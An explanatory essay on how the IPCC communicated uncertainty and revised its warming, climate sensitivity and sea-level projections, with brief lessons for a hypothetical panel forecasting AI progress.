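Many analysts fear that readers will mistake a number based on judgement for a measurement. The UK Government gives this as its reason for using words, since most intelligence judgements are not based on quantitative data. A contributor to The Cipher Brief, a security news site, who has written and edited thousands of assessments, complains that ICD 203 asks analysts to make overly fine distinctions, in steps of five percentage points, and that they rarely use it.

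This objection is much stronger against a single figure such as 72% than against a range. The American bands are 10 to 25 points wide, except for the two at the ends of the scale. "Likely" already means 55–80% in an American report, so printing the range only shows readers how imprecise the judgement is. Analysts can also get used to numbers. Wintle and colleagues describe a trial from 2004 to 2011 in which a Canadian intelligence unit put figures out of ten beside its probability words. Its members objected at first, especially to percentages, but came to accept the numbers and paid more attention to the judgements behind them.

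Communicators also worry that admitting uncertainty reduces trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments that tested this with 4,249 people. In the first, some participants read one estimate of a quantity, such as the number of unemployed people in Britain. Others also saw either a range or a warning that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". On a seven-point scale, average trust in the figure was 4.52 for the estimate alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the warning. Across all four experiments, ranges lowered trust in the figures by 0.15 standard deviations and warnings by 0.55. The ranges had almost no effect on trust in the people who produced the figures.

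The researchers then ran a test on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about one of three versions of an article on unemployment. Readers who saw a range around the unemployment rate thought the figure was less certain, but they did not trust it or the statisticians significantly less.

Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found a similar pattern among 10,519 people in 12 countries during the COVID-19 pandemic. They also tested a projection of the next week's average daily deaths in Britain. Adding a range of 371 to 1,081 around the estimate of 591 did not significantly reduce trust. But they cite another pandemic study in which a range around projected deaths did lower trust in scientists. None of this work covers projections over decades, and it concerns ranges around quantities,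 such as deaths, rather than around probabilities. The closest evidence on probabilities comes from the IPCC statement with "10–33%", which raised perceived agreement among scientists.

### What reports should print

These experiments support printing both ends of the numerical range straight after every probability word, as in "likely (66–100%)". The European Food Safety Authority also warns, in its *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, that words alone can cause significant misunderstanding.

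Authors who can defend a narrower range should print that instead, as in Budescu's example, "likely (65–75%)". In Illinois, narrower ranges cut the typical span that readers gave for "very likely" from 23 points to 11. For an improbable but severe harm, "a small probability (5–10%)" would draw more attention to the harm than "unlikely" does.

A probability range does not make a vaguely described event any clearer. Budescu and colleagues found that readers gave "likely" a higher probability in a sentence about "the most extreme hot nights" than in one about a 4-metre rise in sea level, possibly because the first event was less well defined. If a panel gave a 10–33% probability of "serious harm from AI", readers would know the probability but not which outcomes the panel counted as serious harm.

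Most participants in these studies were members of the public. Juanchich and colleagues call for tests on climate scientists and policymakers, who may know the official definitions better. The experiments also measure only whether the reader's number matches the author's, not whether either number is accurate. If a panel writes "likely (66–100%)" about an event that has a 20% chance of happening, a reader who answers 80% has still understood the sentence as intended.

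## How has the IPCC revised its warming projections, and how well did they hold up?

The IPCC's first warming projections are now old enough to be partly tested against measurements. The headline projection of 1990 was too high, mainly because greenhouse gases and other influences on the climate grew more slowly than the IPCC had assumed. For its 1990 estimate of how strongly the climate responds to those influences, the IPCC adopted a range that a US panel had proposed in 1979. It made only small changes to that range before narrowing it in 2021.

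### The 1990 projection

The IPCC's 1990 *Policymakers Summary* described four paths for emissions. Under "Business-as-Usual", in which governments take few or no steps to limit greenhouse gases, it predicted warming of about 0.3°C per decade over the next century, with a range of 0.2 to 0.5°C. That would make the world about 1°C warmer than in 1990 by 2025. Under the other three paths, which assumed progressively stricter controls, the predicted rate fell from about 0.2°C to about 0.1°C per decade. The summary used the word "predict" for all four paths, although each figure was a projection.

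The IPCC said its range of 0.2 to 0.5°C reflected its judgement of how uncertain the climate's response was. The range left out uncertainty about how much of the emitted gas would stay in the air and how much extra gas a warmer world would release from soils and wetlands.

Since 1990 the world has warmed by roughly 0.2°C per decade, which is at the bottom of the projected range. The Conversation's *20 years on, climate change projections have come true* reports that the climate scientists David Frame and Dáithí Stone checked the projection at its halfway point. The best estimate was about 1.1°C of warming from 1990 to 2030, so they compared half of that, about 0.55°C, with the measured warming by 2010, about 0.39°C. They judged the projection mostly accurate, which is generous because the best estimate was about 40% too high.

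Comparing projected and observed temperatures is not enough to tell why a projection was wrong. The authors may have misjudged how much warming a given amount of greenhouse gas causes, which is a mistake about the climate, or they may only have assumed the wrong emissions, which depend on economic growth, technology and policy. Governments may even cut emissions because they believed the projection, and the world then warms less than projected.

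Skeptical Science, a website that explains climate research, separated these errors for the years up to 2011. It put the 1990 projection for that period at 0.25°C per decade, or 0.2°C when recalculated with the greenhouse gas levels that actually occurred. The observed rate was 0.15 ± 0.08°C per decade. The assumed emissions therefore account for about half of the gap, and the rest is small enough to be natural variation.

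### How 17 old projections performed

Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) applied this correction to 17 projections in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*. Fourteen came from research papers published between 1970 and 1993, and the other three from the first three IPCC reports. The team compared each projection with measured temperatures from its publication until 2017 or the end of the projection.

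Their first test compared projected and observed warming over time. Their second test used radiative forcing, which is the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases, airborne particles and other influences. Doubling carbon dioxide adds about 3.7 watts per square metre of forcing. For each projection and for the real world, the team divided the warming by the increase in human-caused forcing, then multiplied by 3.7 to get the implied warming per doubling of carbon dioxide.

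Suppose a model projects 0.6°C of warming from an extra 1.2 watts per square metre of forcing, and the world then warms by 0.4°C after an extra 0.8 watts. The projected warming was 50% too high because the modellers overestimated emissions. They got the climate's response right, since both cases imply 1.85°C of warming per doubling of CO2.

Ten of the 17 projections matched observations as published, four showed too much warming, and three showed too little. After the correction for forcing, 14 matched. The 1990 IPCC projection matched both before and after the correction, even though its forcing rose 55% faster than the best estimate of what occurred. Dividing its projected warming of 0.3°C per decade by 1.55 gives 0.19°C, close to the observed rate. The middle scenario that the NASA scientist James Hansen published in 1988 overestimated warming by about 54%, largely because his team expected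 too much methane and too many halocarbons, the family of gases that includes CFCs. It matched after the correction.

A projection counted as a match if the 95% range for the difference between projected and observed trends included zero. This test is easy to pass over short periods, when natural variation makes the range wide. The team also gave each projection a skill score, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means the projection did no better than assuming no warming.

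| IPCC report | Period tested | Skill as published | Skill after correcting for forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (1990) | 1990–2017 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Second (1995) | 1995–2017 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Third (2001) | 2001–2017 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Fourth (2007) | 2007–2017 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

These scores can't be used to rank the reports. The uncertainty range for the Third Report's corrected score is −0.13 to 0.98, and the team left the Fourth Report out of the main 17 because ten years of data was not enough.

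The correction lowered some scores, including that of a 1970 projection by the climatologist J. Murray Mitchell, which fell from 0.91 to 0.41. Mitchell and several others at the time assumed that the air would reach its final temperature at once, which ignores the heat that the oceans absorb and so gives too much warming. They also counted carbon dioxide and no other gases, which gives too little, and the two errors cancelled out. The correction changed which projections scored well, but the average skill across all 17 was 0.69 on both tests.

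The study supports trust in projections of global average temperature, the quantity that physics constrains best. It did not test projections of regional rainfall or sea level. Its method would also suit AI if a panel published the growth in computing power it assumed alongside each projection of AI capabilities. Without that figure, nobody could later tell whether a projection missed because the panel misjudged investment or because its theory of progress was wrong.

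### Climate sensitivity since 1979

Climate sensitivity is the long-run warming caused by doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. It is the standard measure of how strongly the climate responds.

| Assessment | Range | Probability attached to the range | Best estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National Research Council (1979) | 1.5–4.5°C | None | About 3°C |
| IPCC First Report (1990) | 1.5–4.5°C | None | 2.5°C |
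| IPCC Fourth Report (2007) | 2–4.5°C | Likely | About 3°C |
| IPCC Fifth Report (2013) | 1.5–4.5°C | Likely | None given |
| IPCC Sixth Report (2021) | 2.5–4°C | Likely | 3°C |

The 1979 range came from a panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney. According to Forster, Hausfather and colleagues (2020), it rested largely on the first two global climate models, which disagreed. By 1990 there were more models, with results from 1.9 to 5.2°C. Most were close to 4°C, but recent runs with a more detailed treatment of clouds were in the lower half of that spread. The IPCC concluded that the models did not justify changing the accepted range of 1.5 to 4.5°C. It needed a single number for its projections and chose 2.5°C, because the warming of the previous century suggested a fairly low sensitivity. The reports of 1995 and 2001 kept the range.

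In 2007 the IPCC combined models with evidence from measured warming and past climates. It raised the lower limit to 2°C and kept the upper limit at 4.5°C. IPCC (2007) found that, among studies based on observations, those using the fullest information generally put the most likely value between 2 and 3°C. Much higher values fitted observations less well, but the IPCC could not exclude them.

The Fifth Report moved the lower limit for climate sensitivity back to 1.5°C. Warming had slowed between 1998 and 2012, and some studies that calculated sensitivity from measured warming gave lower values than other methods did. The IPCC's 2013 *Summary for Policymakers* attributed the slowdown, with medium confidence, in roughly equal measure to natural variation and to weaker forcing caused by volcanic eruptions and a dip in the Sun's output. A later study described on Skeptical Science, using temperature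 data up to 2011, estimated sensitivity at 2.5°C and attributed the lower limit partly to the observations the IPCC had considered.

The most important new finding before the Sixth Report was that past warming is an incomplete guide to future warming. Some parts of the ocean have warmed faster than others, and this pattern affects how much heat escapes to space by changing clouds. Scientists expect the pattern to change over the coming decades, making the climate more sensitive than the record so far implies. Measured warming can therefore rule out very low climate sensitivity but cannot, on its own, rule out high sensitivity. Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues (2021), in *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity*, write that this finding and better data on temperature and forcing reconcile estimates that had seemed to conflict in 2013.

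The IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report (2021) estimated climate sensitivity, the long-term warming from a doubling of CO2, from four kinds of evidence: the physics of clouds and other feedbacks, warming since the nineteenth century, past climates such as ice ages, and statistical links between climate models' simulations of the present and their sensitivity. If two independent kinds of evidence each make a value below 2°C improbable, together they make it even less probable. The IPCC judged that sensitivity was very likely between 2 and 5°C. It set each limit of the narrower "likely" range about halfway between the best estimate of 3°C and the outer limit, which gives 2.5 to 4°C. It had only medium confidence in the 5°C limit because it could not rule out higher values.

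The IPCC chapter drew on a review that 25 scientists started after a 2015 workshop. In *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*, Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020) asked what would have to be true for sensitivity to be very low or very high. They found a value below 2°C hard to reconcile with feedback physics, measured warming or past climates. The strongest evidence against a value above 4.5°C was the amount of cooling at the height of the last ice age. They calculated a 66% range of 2.6 to 3.9°C, which stayed within 2.3 to 4.5°C when they varied their assumptions. Four of the chapter's 12 lead authors had co-written the review, so the close match between the review's range and the IPCC's is not independent confirmation.

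### Was the old range an anchor?

In 1998 Jeroen van der Sluijs and colleagues argued that experts had anchored on a climate sensitivity range of 1.5 to 4.5°C. They said the range survived because scientists and policymakers had come to rely on it, while scientists changed what it meant. According to Lahn's *Boundary Objects*, van der Sluijs and colleagues treated climate sensitivity as an especially stable "boundary object", a shared concept that lets groups with different aims work together.

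In 1979, Charney's panel gave no probability that the true value lay inside its range. In 2013 the IPCC gave the same range but called it "likely", which allows up to a one-in-three chance that the value lies outside. If Charney's panel meant its range as outer limits, the scientists of 2013 were less sure than those of 1979. If it meant a rough central range, they may have been equally sure. Without a probability, nobody can tell which it meant.

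Defenders of the IPCC can reply that the evidence did not justify changing the sensitivity range. Until 2001 the panel relied mainly on the sensitivities of climate models, which Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues report have not converged despite decades of work. The spread among the latest models is wider than in the previous generation. It would have been wrong to narrow the range just to show progress. The IPCC did change the range in 2007 and reversed that change six years later, which a panel trying to protect its earlier estimate would probably not have done.

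The anchoring charge is most convincing for 1990. The IPCC's report that year treated the accepted range as correct unless model results justified changing it, even though some results were well above its upper limit. The models were also a weak check on the range. Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues explain that modelling groups sometimes adjust or discard a model with unusual results before publication. If some groups used the accepted range to decide what was unusual, their models would have seemed to confirm it.

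Anchoring explains the later revisions less well. In 2013 the IPCC lowered a limit that it had itself raised, and Sherwood and colleagues derived their estimate from the evidence and tested how much it depended on their starting assumptions. To rule out anchoring, a panel could collect its members' estimates before showing them the previous report's number, much as the 2010 guidance suggests for group discussions.

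In the abstract of *The Limits of Consensus* (2007), Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues warn that policymakers can anchor on numbers too, because the IPCC's emphasis on consensus draws attention to expected outcomes. They wanted governments to hear more about extreme possibilities that a consensus may exclude or play down. A minister who remembered only the range of 1.5 to 4.5°C from the 2013 summary would have missed that the same sentence allowed up to a 10% chance of more than 6°C.

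### Models that ran too hot

As work began on the Sixth Report, modelling centres around the world released a new generation of climate models, known as CMIP6. According to Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle 'hot models'* (2022), 18% of these models had a sensitivity above 5°C, and 27% were more sensitive than any model in the previous generation. Some warmed more because modellers had corrected errors in how the models represented clouds of mixed ice and water outside the tropics.

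In earlier reports, the IPCC mostly treated each model as an equally good estimate and used their average and spread. This worked tolerably well while the spread happened to match the range from other evidence. But models share code, so their estimates are not independent, and a cluster of models that projected high warming would have pulled up the average.

Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues compared the models with observations. Both hot and cool models could match the warming measured since the nineteenth century, because some hot ones had strong cooling from air pollution that offset their high sensitivity. Since the 1970s pollution has masked less of the warming, and over that period the hot models generally warmed more than the world did. Researchers had run a few of the hot models for the last ice age and two warm periods in the distant past, and the simulated temperatures also fell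 outside the range reconstructed for those times.

The IPCC then averaged the results of three studies that had weighted the models by how well they reproduced past warming. It combined this average with results from an emulator, a simple climate model that it had set to match the assessed range of climate sensitivity. The resulting warming projections for 2100 are 0.2 to 0.7°C lower than the plain average of the new models, depending on the emissions scenario.

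The IPCC also stopped counting the models' own sensitivities as evidence. It had already used models to interpret ice ages, past warming and feedbacks, so counting their sensitivities too would have used the same information twice. The change also made it harder for the accepted range to influence the evidence used to support it.

The IPCC supplied its new projections only for global average temperature and sea level, but a researcher who studies heatwaves or rainfall in one region needs detailed model output. Many such researchers averaged all the new models, including the hot ones. The Carbon Brief article proposes using only models whose shorter-term response to rising carbon dioxide is within the IPCC's likely range, which reproduces the official projections but discards 40% of the models. It also suggests studying what happens at 2°C of warming, whenever each model reaches it. This approach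 can use all the models, but officials still need a separate estimate of when the world will reach 2°C.

Other researchers object to the first proposal, including Bloch-Johnson, Rugenstein and colleagues in *Climate impact assessments should not discount 'hot' models* (2022). Maria Rugenstein had also co-written the 2020 review, so a scientist can accept its narrower range without dropping the hot models. *Is equilibrium climate sensitivity clouding our judgement* (2024), from New Zealand's Deep South Challenge research programme, also finds them useful for exploring the effects of very high warming, and the IPCC kept them for that purpose. Planners who want the most probable outcome should leave them out or give them little weight, but those testing whether a dam would survive a bad case need them.

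### Recent warming

2024 was the first calendar year in which the global average temperature was more than 1.5°C above its late nineteenth-century level. *Global Warming Has Accelerated* (Hansen et al., 2025) argues that air pollution had been offsetting more warming than the IPCC estimated, and that cleaner shipping fuel has since reduced that effect. It puts climate sensitivity at about 4.5°C, above the Sixth Report's likely range.

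Other recent work supports the IPCC's range or a narrower one. In *Last Glacial Maximum pattern effects reduce climate sensitivity estimates*, Cooper and colleagues (2024) found that earlier researchers had inferred too high a sensitivity from the last ice age, because ice sheets had amplified the cooling in places where the climate responds strongly. Combining this correction with the other evidence gives a sensitivity of 2.9°C, with a 66% range of 2.4 to 3.5°C. Myhre and colleagues (2025) found that models with a sensitivity below 2.5°C fail to reproduce the recent growth, measured by satellites, in the amount of heat the Earth retains.

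The IPCC will have to decide in its Seventh Report how much weight to give a few very warm years. It faced the opposite problem in its Fifth Report in 2013, after a run of years with slow warming. That report found that models matched the warming trend over 1951 to 2012 but could miss it over 10 to 15 years. Unless the new observations also reveal something about clouds or pollution, the recent heat is weak evidence for raising the projected range.

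### Changing a number and explaining the change

The IPCC's 1995 *Summary for Policymakers* lowered the best estimate of warming between 1990 and 2100 from about 3°C to about 2°C. It explained that the estimate fell because the new projections used scenarios with lower emissions, included the cooling effect of sulphate pollution, and better represented how carbon moves between air, land and sea. The best estimate of climate sensitivity was still 2.5°C, so a careful reader could see that the estimate had not fallen because scientists now thought the climate was less responsive.

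The 2013 explanation was much less useful. The IPCC attributed the change in the lower limit to better understanding, a longer temperature record and new estimates of forcing, which could describe almost any revision. It did not say which of these had moved the limit, or how far. In a footnote, it said it could not give a best estimate because the different kinds of evidence disagreed. Warren Pearce (2013), a researcher at the University of Nottingham, thought this footnote was perhaps more interesting than the new range. A leaked draft had revealed the new lower limit months earlier, and according to Scientific American's *IPCC Revises Climate Sensitivity*, climate sceptics took it as proof that earlier estimates had been exaggerated. A fuller explanation might not have changed the sceptics' minds, but it would have helped officials judge whether they were right.

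The Sixth Report explained why measured warming had led to lower estimates in 2013 and why the IPCC no longer thought this evidence could set the upper limit. Its Technical Summary charts every assessed range since 1979, with the kinds of evidence behind each. The chart doesn't show how much each kind of evidence moved the range, so a reader still has to look in the chapter for the reasons.

An AI panel will need to explain changes of this kind more often, because its figures will move faster. Suppose it projects one year that AI agents will complete week-long tasks by 2029, and the next year revises the date to 2028. The date may have moved because companies bought more computing power than expected, because each unit of computing power produced more capable systems, or because researchers replaced the test. Officials would draw different conclusions from each, so the panel should state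 how many months of the change each cause accounts for.

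## Where did errors persist, and what removed them?

Two mistakes in the IPCC's Fourth Assessment Report of 2007 lasted for years. *The Physical Science Basis* openly left rapid changes in polar ice flow out of its sea-level range because its authors could not agree how to estimate them, and the IPCC did not plot a severe case for governments until 2021. *Impacts, Adaptation and Vulnerability* repeated a false claim, which nobody had checked, that the Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035. The IPCC withdrew it in January 2010. A panel needs different safeguards against known omissions and unchecked claims.

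### What the 2007 range left out

Sea level rises because water expands as it warms and because ice on land melts or slides into the sea faster than snow replaces it. In the years before the 2007 report, scientists saw glaciers at the edges of Greenland and Antarctica speed up. One reason is that floating ice shelves hold back the ice behind them, which flows faster once the shelves break up. The computer models of the time could not reproduce this speedup.

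The IPCC projected that sea level would rise by 0.18 to 0.59 m between the late twentieth century and the 2090s, across six emissions scenarios. Stefan Rahmstorf, an oceanographer in the German delegation at the approval meeting, explained the figures on the climate scientists' website RealClimate (2007). In the warmest scenario, the best estimates were 28 cm from warmer water, 12 cm from mountain glaciers and minus 3 cm from the surface of the two ice sheets, because the IPCC expected extra snow in Antarctica to outweigh melting in Greenland. The IPCC added 3 cm for faster ice flow by assuming that the flow measured between 1993 and 2003 would stay the same for a century. The total was 40 cm, with no net contribution from the ice sheets. They hold nearly all of the world's land ice, which could raise sea level by about 65 m if it melted.

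The IPCC did warn its readers, heading the column of figures "Model-based range excluding future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". Below the figures, it explained that the top of the range would rise by 0.1 to 0.2 m if ice flow grew in line with global temperature. It added that larger values were possible, but that scientists understood too little to give a best estimate or an upper limit.

Two other weaknesses were harder to find. The sea-level range covered less warming than the temperature range printed beside it, and Rahmstorf thought that covering the full temperature range could add about 15 cm to the upper end. The models had also underestimated past sea-level rise, giving 1.2 mm per year for 1961 to 2003 when measurements showed 1.8 mm. The German delegates asked for this mismatch to appear in the Summary for Policymakers, but it appeared only in the long report.

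### How the warning got separated from the number

The top of the IPCC's range for sea-level rise fell from 88 cm in 2001 to 59 cm in 2007. Many journalists therefore reported, as good news, that scientists expected the sea to rise much less. Rahmstorf calculated how much of the drop came from a change in what the IPCC counted.

| Adjustment to the 2001 range | Top of the range |
|---|---|
| As published in 2001 | 88 cm |
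| Without the allowance for uncertainty about land ice | 70 cm |
| Ending in 2095 instead of 2100 | 65 cm |
| Using a 90% interval instead of a 95% one | 62 cm |
| As published in 2007 | 59 cm |

A like-for-like comparison shows a fall of about 3 cm, not 29 cm. Some delegates asked for such a comparison in the summary, but the meeting declined because it was too complicated. The IPCC printed one sentence saying that the 2001 report would have had similar ranges if it had treated uncertainty in the same way.

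The German delegation proposed another remedy, which was to take the 3 cm for ice flow out of the table and discuss all of the ice-flow uncertainty in the text. The figures would have been slightly lower, but readers could have seen that the table contained only what scientists could model. No other delegation supported this, and the authors objected that they could not recalculate the ranges quickly. The published table therefore included some ice flow under a heading that excluded future changes in ice flow, which is hard for even a careful reader to follow.

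In the impacts volume, which planners were more likely to read, the IPCC instead attributed the smaller projections mainly to better estimates of how much heat the ocean absorbs. It did mention that the figures left out ice-flow processes "due to insufficient understanding", but a planner who read only that volume would have thought that sea level had become a somewhat smaller problem.

Some coastal planners added their own margin to the IPCC's range instead of taking 59 cm as their limit, and the margin varied between governments. In 2008 New Zealand's environment ministry advised local councils to plan for 0.5 m by the 2090s and to consider the consequences of at least 0.8 m. In 2009 CSIRO, Australia's science agency, prepared scenarios of up to 1.1 m for a national assessment. Auckland Council's *Sea-level rise synthesis for Auckland* (2011) collected benchmarks like these from both countries.

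Four years after the 2007 report, officials who needed a severe case could find one on an IPCC website. In guidance from the IPCC's data service for people who study coastal impacts, IPCC (2011) offered scenarios for cases where the assessed range was insufficient. The guidance stated that it was not an update to the 2007 report, and it represented only its authors' views.

### From the Fifth Report to the Sixth

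*Evolution of 21st Century Sea-level Rise Projections* (Garner, Weiss and colleagues, 2018) compiles the projections from 74 studies since the early 1980s, including the IPCC's reports. Successive IPCC reports are difficult to compare because their ranges have different meanings.

| IPCC report | Rise by about 2100 | What the range describes | Treatment of the ice sheets |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (1990) | 0.31–1.10 m | Extremes across scenarios | Assumed stable |
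| Second (1996) | 0.13–0.94 m | Extremes across scenarios | Small contribution |
| Third (2001) | 0.09–0.88 m | Extremes across scenarios | Collapse in West Antarctica left out as very unlikely |
| Fourth (2007) | 0.18–0.59 m | 90% interval for each scenario | Recent flow held constant |
| Fifth (2013) | 0.26–0.82 m | Likely (at least 66%) | Faster flow included, but not a self-sustaining retreat |
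| Sixth (2021) | 0.28–1.01 m | Likely (at least 66%) | Faster flow included, with a severe case shown separately |

The Fifth Report raised the range mainly because it could now include faster flow in both ice sheets. It had more research to draw on. Garner and colleagues found no new global projections between the 2001 and 2007 reports, and 20 new studies between 2007 and 2013. The IPCC reviews published work, so it had little to review for the 2007 report.

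The Fifth Report still left out marine ice sheet instability. Parts of West Antarctica rest on rock that lies below sea level and slopes down towards the interior. If the edge of the ice retreats into deeper water, more ice flows out, which causes further retreat. The IPCC wrote that this could add several tenths of a metre to sea level but could not say precisely how likely it was.

The switch to "likely" ranges created a new problem. The University of Southampton's press release *IPCC sea-level rise scenarios not fit for purpose for high-risk coastal areas* (2015), on research by the coastal scientist Jochen Hinkel and others, notes that the Fifth Report allowed up to a one-in-three chance of a rise outside 0.28 to 0.98 m. People who live behind a sea wall want to know about rises outside that range. London, for example, relies on a barrier across the Thames, and its planners worried that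 the sea might rise too fast for them to upgrade or replace it.

The Sixth Report kept the likely range and added a severe case. Under the highest of its main emissions scenarios, the likely rise by 2100 was 0.63 to 1.01 m, but the IPCC said that a rise approaching 2 m could not be ruled out. It drew this possibility as a dashed curve above the shaded likely ranges. Turner et al. (2023) note in *Illustrative Multi Centennial Projections of Global Mean Sea Level Rise* that a rise of more than 15 m by 2300 was also possible in that scenario. *The evolution of 21st century sea-level projections from IPCC AR5 to AR6* (2023) found good agreement between the two reports' median values, so the 2021 report mostly gave officials new information about the extreme.

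This presentation solves the main problem of 2007, because a reader who looks at the chart for the likely range will also see the severe case. One weakness is that a planner could mistake the dashed curve for the worst case. According to the IPCC's caption, the curve shows the 83rd percentile of the projections that include the poorly understood ice processes, so about one in six of those projections is higher.

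The label "low-likelihood, high-impact" is also misleading here. A reader may think the IPCC has estimated a small probability, when it has only judged that the curve is outside the range it considers likely. The IPCC has low confidence in projections of these ice processes, so it cannot say how improbable the curve is. Garner and colleagues call this "deep uncertainty", meaning that experts do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or probabilities.

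Research since 2021 has not settled how high the severe-case curve should be. A study from Dartmouth College, described in SciTechDaily's *Rethinking the “Doomsday Glacier”* (2024), used detailed models and found that a rapid collapse of Thwaites Glacier in West Antarctica this century is highly unlikely. Others think the models still miss important processes. ICCI's *Without Emissions Cuts, A Real Risk of Extreme Sea-level Rise by 2100* (2026) summarises a paper from April 2026 that urges the IPCC to keep extreme sea-level risk in its Seventh Report and finds that planning for at least 1 m of rise this century may be necessary. Since the severe case has its own curve, the IPCC can raise or lower that curve in the next report without changing the likely range.

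### Why the authors gave no estimate

O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012), in *The rapid disintegration of projections*, interviewed the scientists involved and studied IPCC documents to find out why agreement about West Antarctica broke down. In 2001, the IPCC judged the ice sheet stable for the next century and gave an upper limit for its long-term loss. In 2007 it did neither. The main cause was new evidence that the ice was speeding up, which made scientists doubt their models. But the IPCC had also changed its writing teams and chapter structure, which made it harder to settle on a range.

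Working Group I could have given a range for the long-term loss of ice despite disagreement. *On the rapid disintegration of projections* (Curry 2012) reprints passages in which O'Reilly and colleagues compare other parts of the same assessment. The section on climate sensitivity showed a wide spread of results with their probabilities, and Working Group II gave a range for the long-term loss of ice and rated its confidence in it. Only Working Group I gave no such range. None of the people interviewed mentioned pressure to reach a consensus, so senior scientists probably did not cause the omission by suppressing a minority view.

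*Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) lists other options the assessment's writers had. They could have used the existing ice-sheet models with a warning, described their range as a probable minimum, or printed several rough estimates side by side, though most of those estimates had not yet passed peer review. Several of the writers later said that holding the ice flow constant was the best judgement possible with the information they had.

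Judith Curry, a climate scientist who often criticises the IPCC, found no misconduct in this, but she thought that the 2001 report had been overconfident and that the 2007 report should have stated plainly what had changed and why. Her criticism is fair. In 2001 the IPCC called a collapse in West Antarctica "very unlikely" this century, and six years later it said that it could not judge the ice sheet's future. The summary did not set these statements side by side, so officials had no simple way to learn that scientists had become less sure.

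### Was the IPCC too cautious?

In a more general explanation, Brysse and colleagues argue that scientists tend to "err on the side of least drama". Scientists value restraint and objectivity, so they demand more evidence for an alarming claim than for a mild one. A tendency to stay close to earlier numbers would produce errors in both directions, but this tendency would mostly produce underestimates.

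Brysse and colleagues illustrate the pressure on scientists with a false alarm. In February 1992, NASA scientists warned that a hole in the ozone layer could open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected and no hole formed. The *Washington Times* accused NASA of crying wolf, and a NASA spokesman said the agency would put out no more press releases until it had a complete story. Brysse and colleagues knew of no comparable case in which critics attacked scientists for being too undramatic. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told them that scientists' best guesses about the climate were often more pessimistic than those in IPCC reports.

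They also reviewed earlier comparisons of IPCC projections with observations. The 2001 report had projected a sea-level rise of less than 2 mm per year, but the sea rose 3.3 mm per year from 1993 to 2006. A 2008 paper by the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr found that the sea had risen faster than projected in two of the first three reports, and more slowly than the middle projection in the 1990 report. These comparisons share much of their data, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent comparisons would. O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer also co-wrote the caution paper, so largely the same team produced both explanations of the 2007 decision.

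Critics of this thesis have good counterexamples. The IPCC's 1990 projection of warming was too high. Its 2007 findings on hurricanes were somewhat more forceful than a later assessment by ten experts, as Brysse and colleagues acknowledge. Gavin Schmidt's *The best case for worst case scenarios* (2019) adds examples from individual scientists, some of whom extended a curve to predict the imminent loss of Arctic sea ice. Schmidt, a NASA climate scientist, says he and others objected because the prediction lacked physics, not because they disliked drama.

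Schmidt's explanation is that scientists prefer results they can calculate to those they can only describe. This fits the 2007 case well. The projection included only the processes that scientists could model, and they described the rest in words. The number was too low because the missing process raised the sea. If that process had lowered the sea, leaving it out would have made the number too high. A panel looking for its own errors should therefore list what its models omit and ask which way each omission would push the result.

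Newer comparisons with measurements also give the caution thesis only partial support. Torbjörn Törnqvist and colleagues used three decades of satellite data to check the IPCC's 1996 projection. Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on* reports that the IPCC projected a rise of almost 8 cm over 30 years and that the sea rose 9 cm. But the IPCC underestimated the contribution of ice sheets by more than 2 cm. Its estimates of the other contributions must therefore have been too high by about 1 cm, which would have hidden part of the ice-sheet error from a panel that checked only the total.

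This cancellation may not last. The rate of sea-level rise roughly doubled over those 30 years, and the ice sheets could contribute far more in future than the expansion of warming water can. A good match over 30 years is therefore weak evidence that a projection for 2100 is right.

In *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations*, Camargo and colleagues (2026) found that the projections agreed with measurements over 96% of the ocean's area once the researchers had removed natural variation. For the part of sea-level change that comes from added water and ice, the projections tended to be too high, whereas a cautious bias would have made them too low.

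Garner and colleagues are more sympathetic to the caution thesis. They found that most upper estimates from individual studies of high emissions were above the IPCC's. Part of this gap arises because many of those studies report a 95th percentile, while the Fifth Report stopped at about the 83rd. They suggest that large groups of authors may also settle on moderate results, and that the IPCC leaves out coastal risk managers, who tend to ask for the high estimates. The comparison cannot show which of these explanations matters most.

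The IPCC's 2007 range for sea level rise was probably too low, but some of its critics' figures were probably much too high. After 2007, several scientists used "semi-empirical" models, which extend the past relationship between temperature and sea level into the future. Rahmstorf (2010), in *A new view on sea level rise*, compares the IPCC's central estimate for a middling scenario, 35 cm by the 2090s, with 114 cm from one such model. The Fifth Report gave these methods low confidence, and its likely range for 2100 stayed below 1 m even for the highest emissions. Perrette and Mengel (2025), in *Relative sea level projections constrained by historical trends at tide gauge sites*, fitted a model to past records from tide gauges and satellites and obtained global projections similar to the Sixth Report's.

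The best explanation for the 2007 error is therefore that the authors had no accepted way to show a risk they could not model, and the IPCC's habits gave them little reason to invent one. Caution may have made the mildest option more attractive, but the evidence does not show that the IPCC generally underestimates.

### The Himalayan claim

The false claim about glaciers appeared in the same assessment, in the Asia chapter of the impacts volume. The chapter stated that Himalayan glaciers were receding faster than any others and that, at the present rate, the likelihood of their disappearing by 2035 or sooner was "very high". Hundreds of millions of people live downstream and use the meltwater.

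The date came from a WWF report that was not based on peer-reviewed research, according to Sustainability Matters' *Glaciologist responds to doubts over Himalayan melt* (2010). It traces back to a 1999 *New Scientist* article by the journalist Fred Pearce, based on an interview with the Indian glaciologist Syed Iqbal Hasnain. Science 2.0's *Himalayan Hype* stresses that the figures came from media accounts of Hasnain's remarks, not from his own research.

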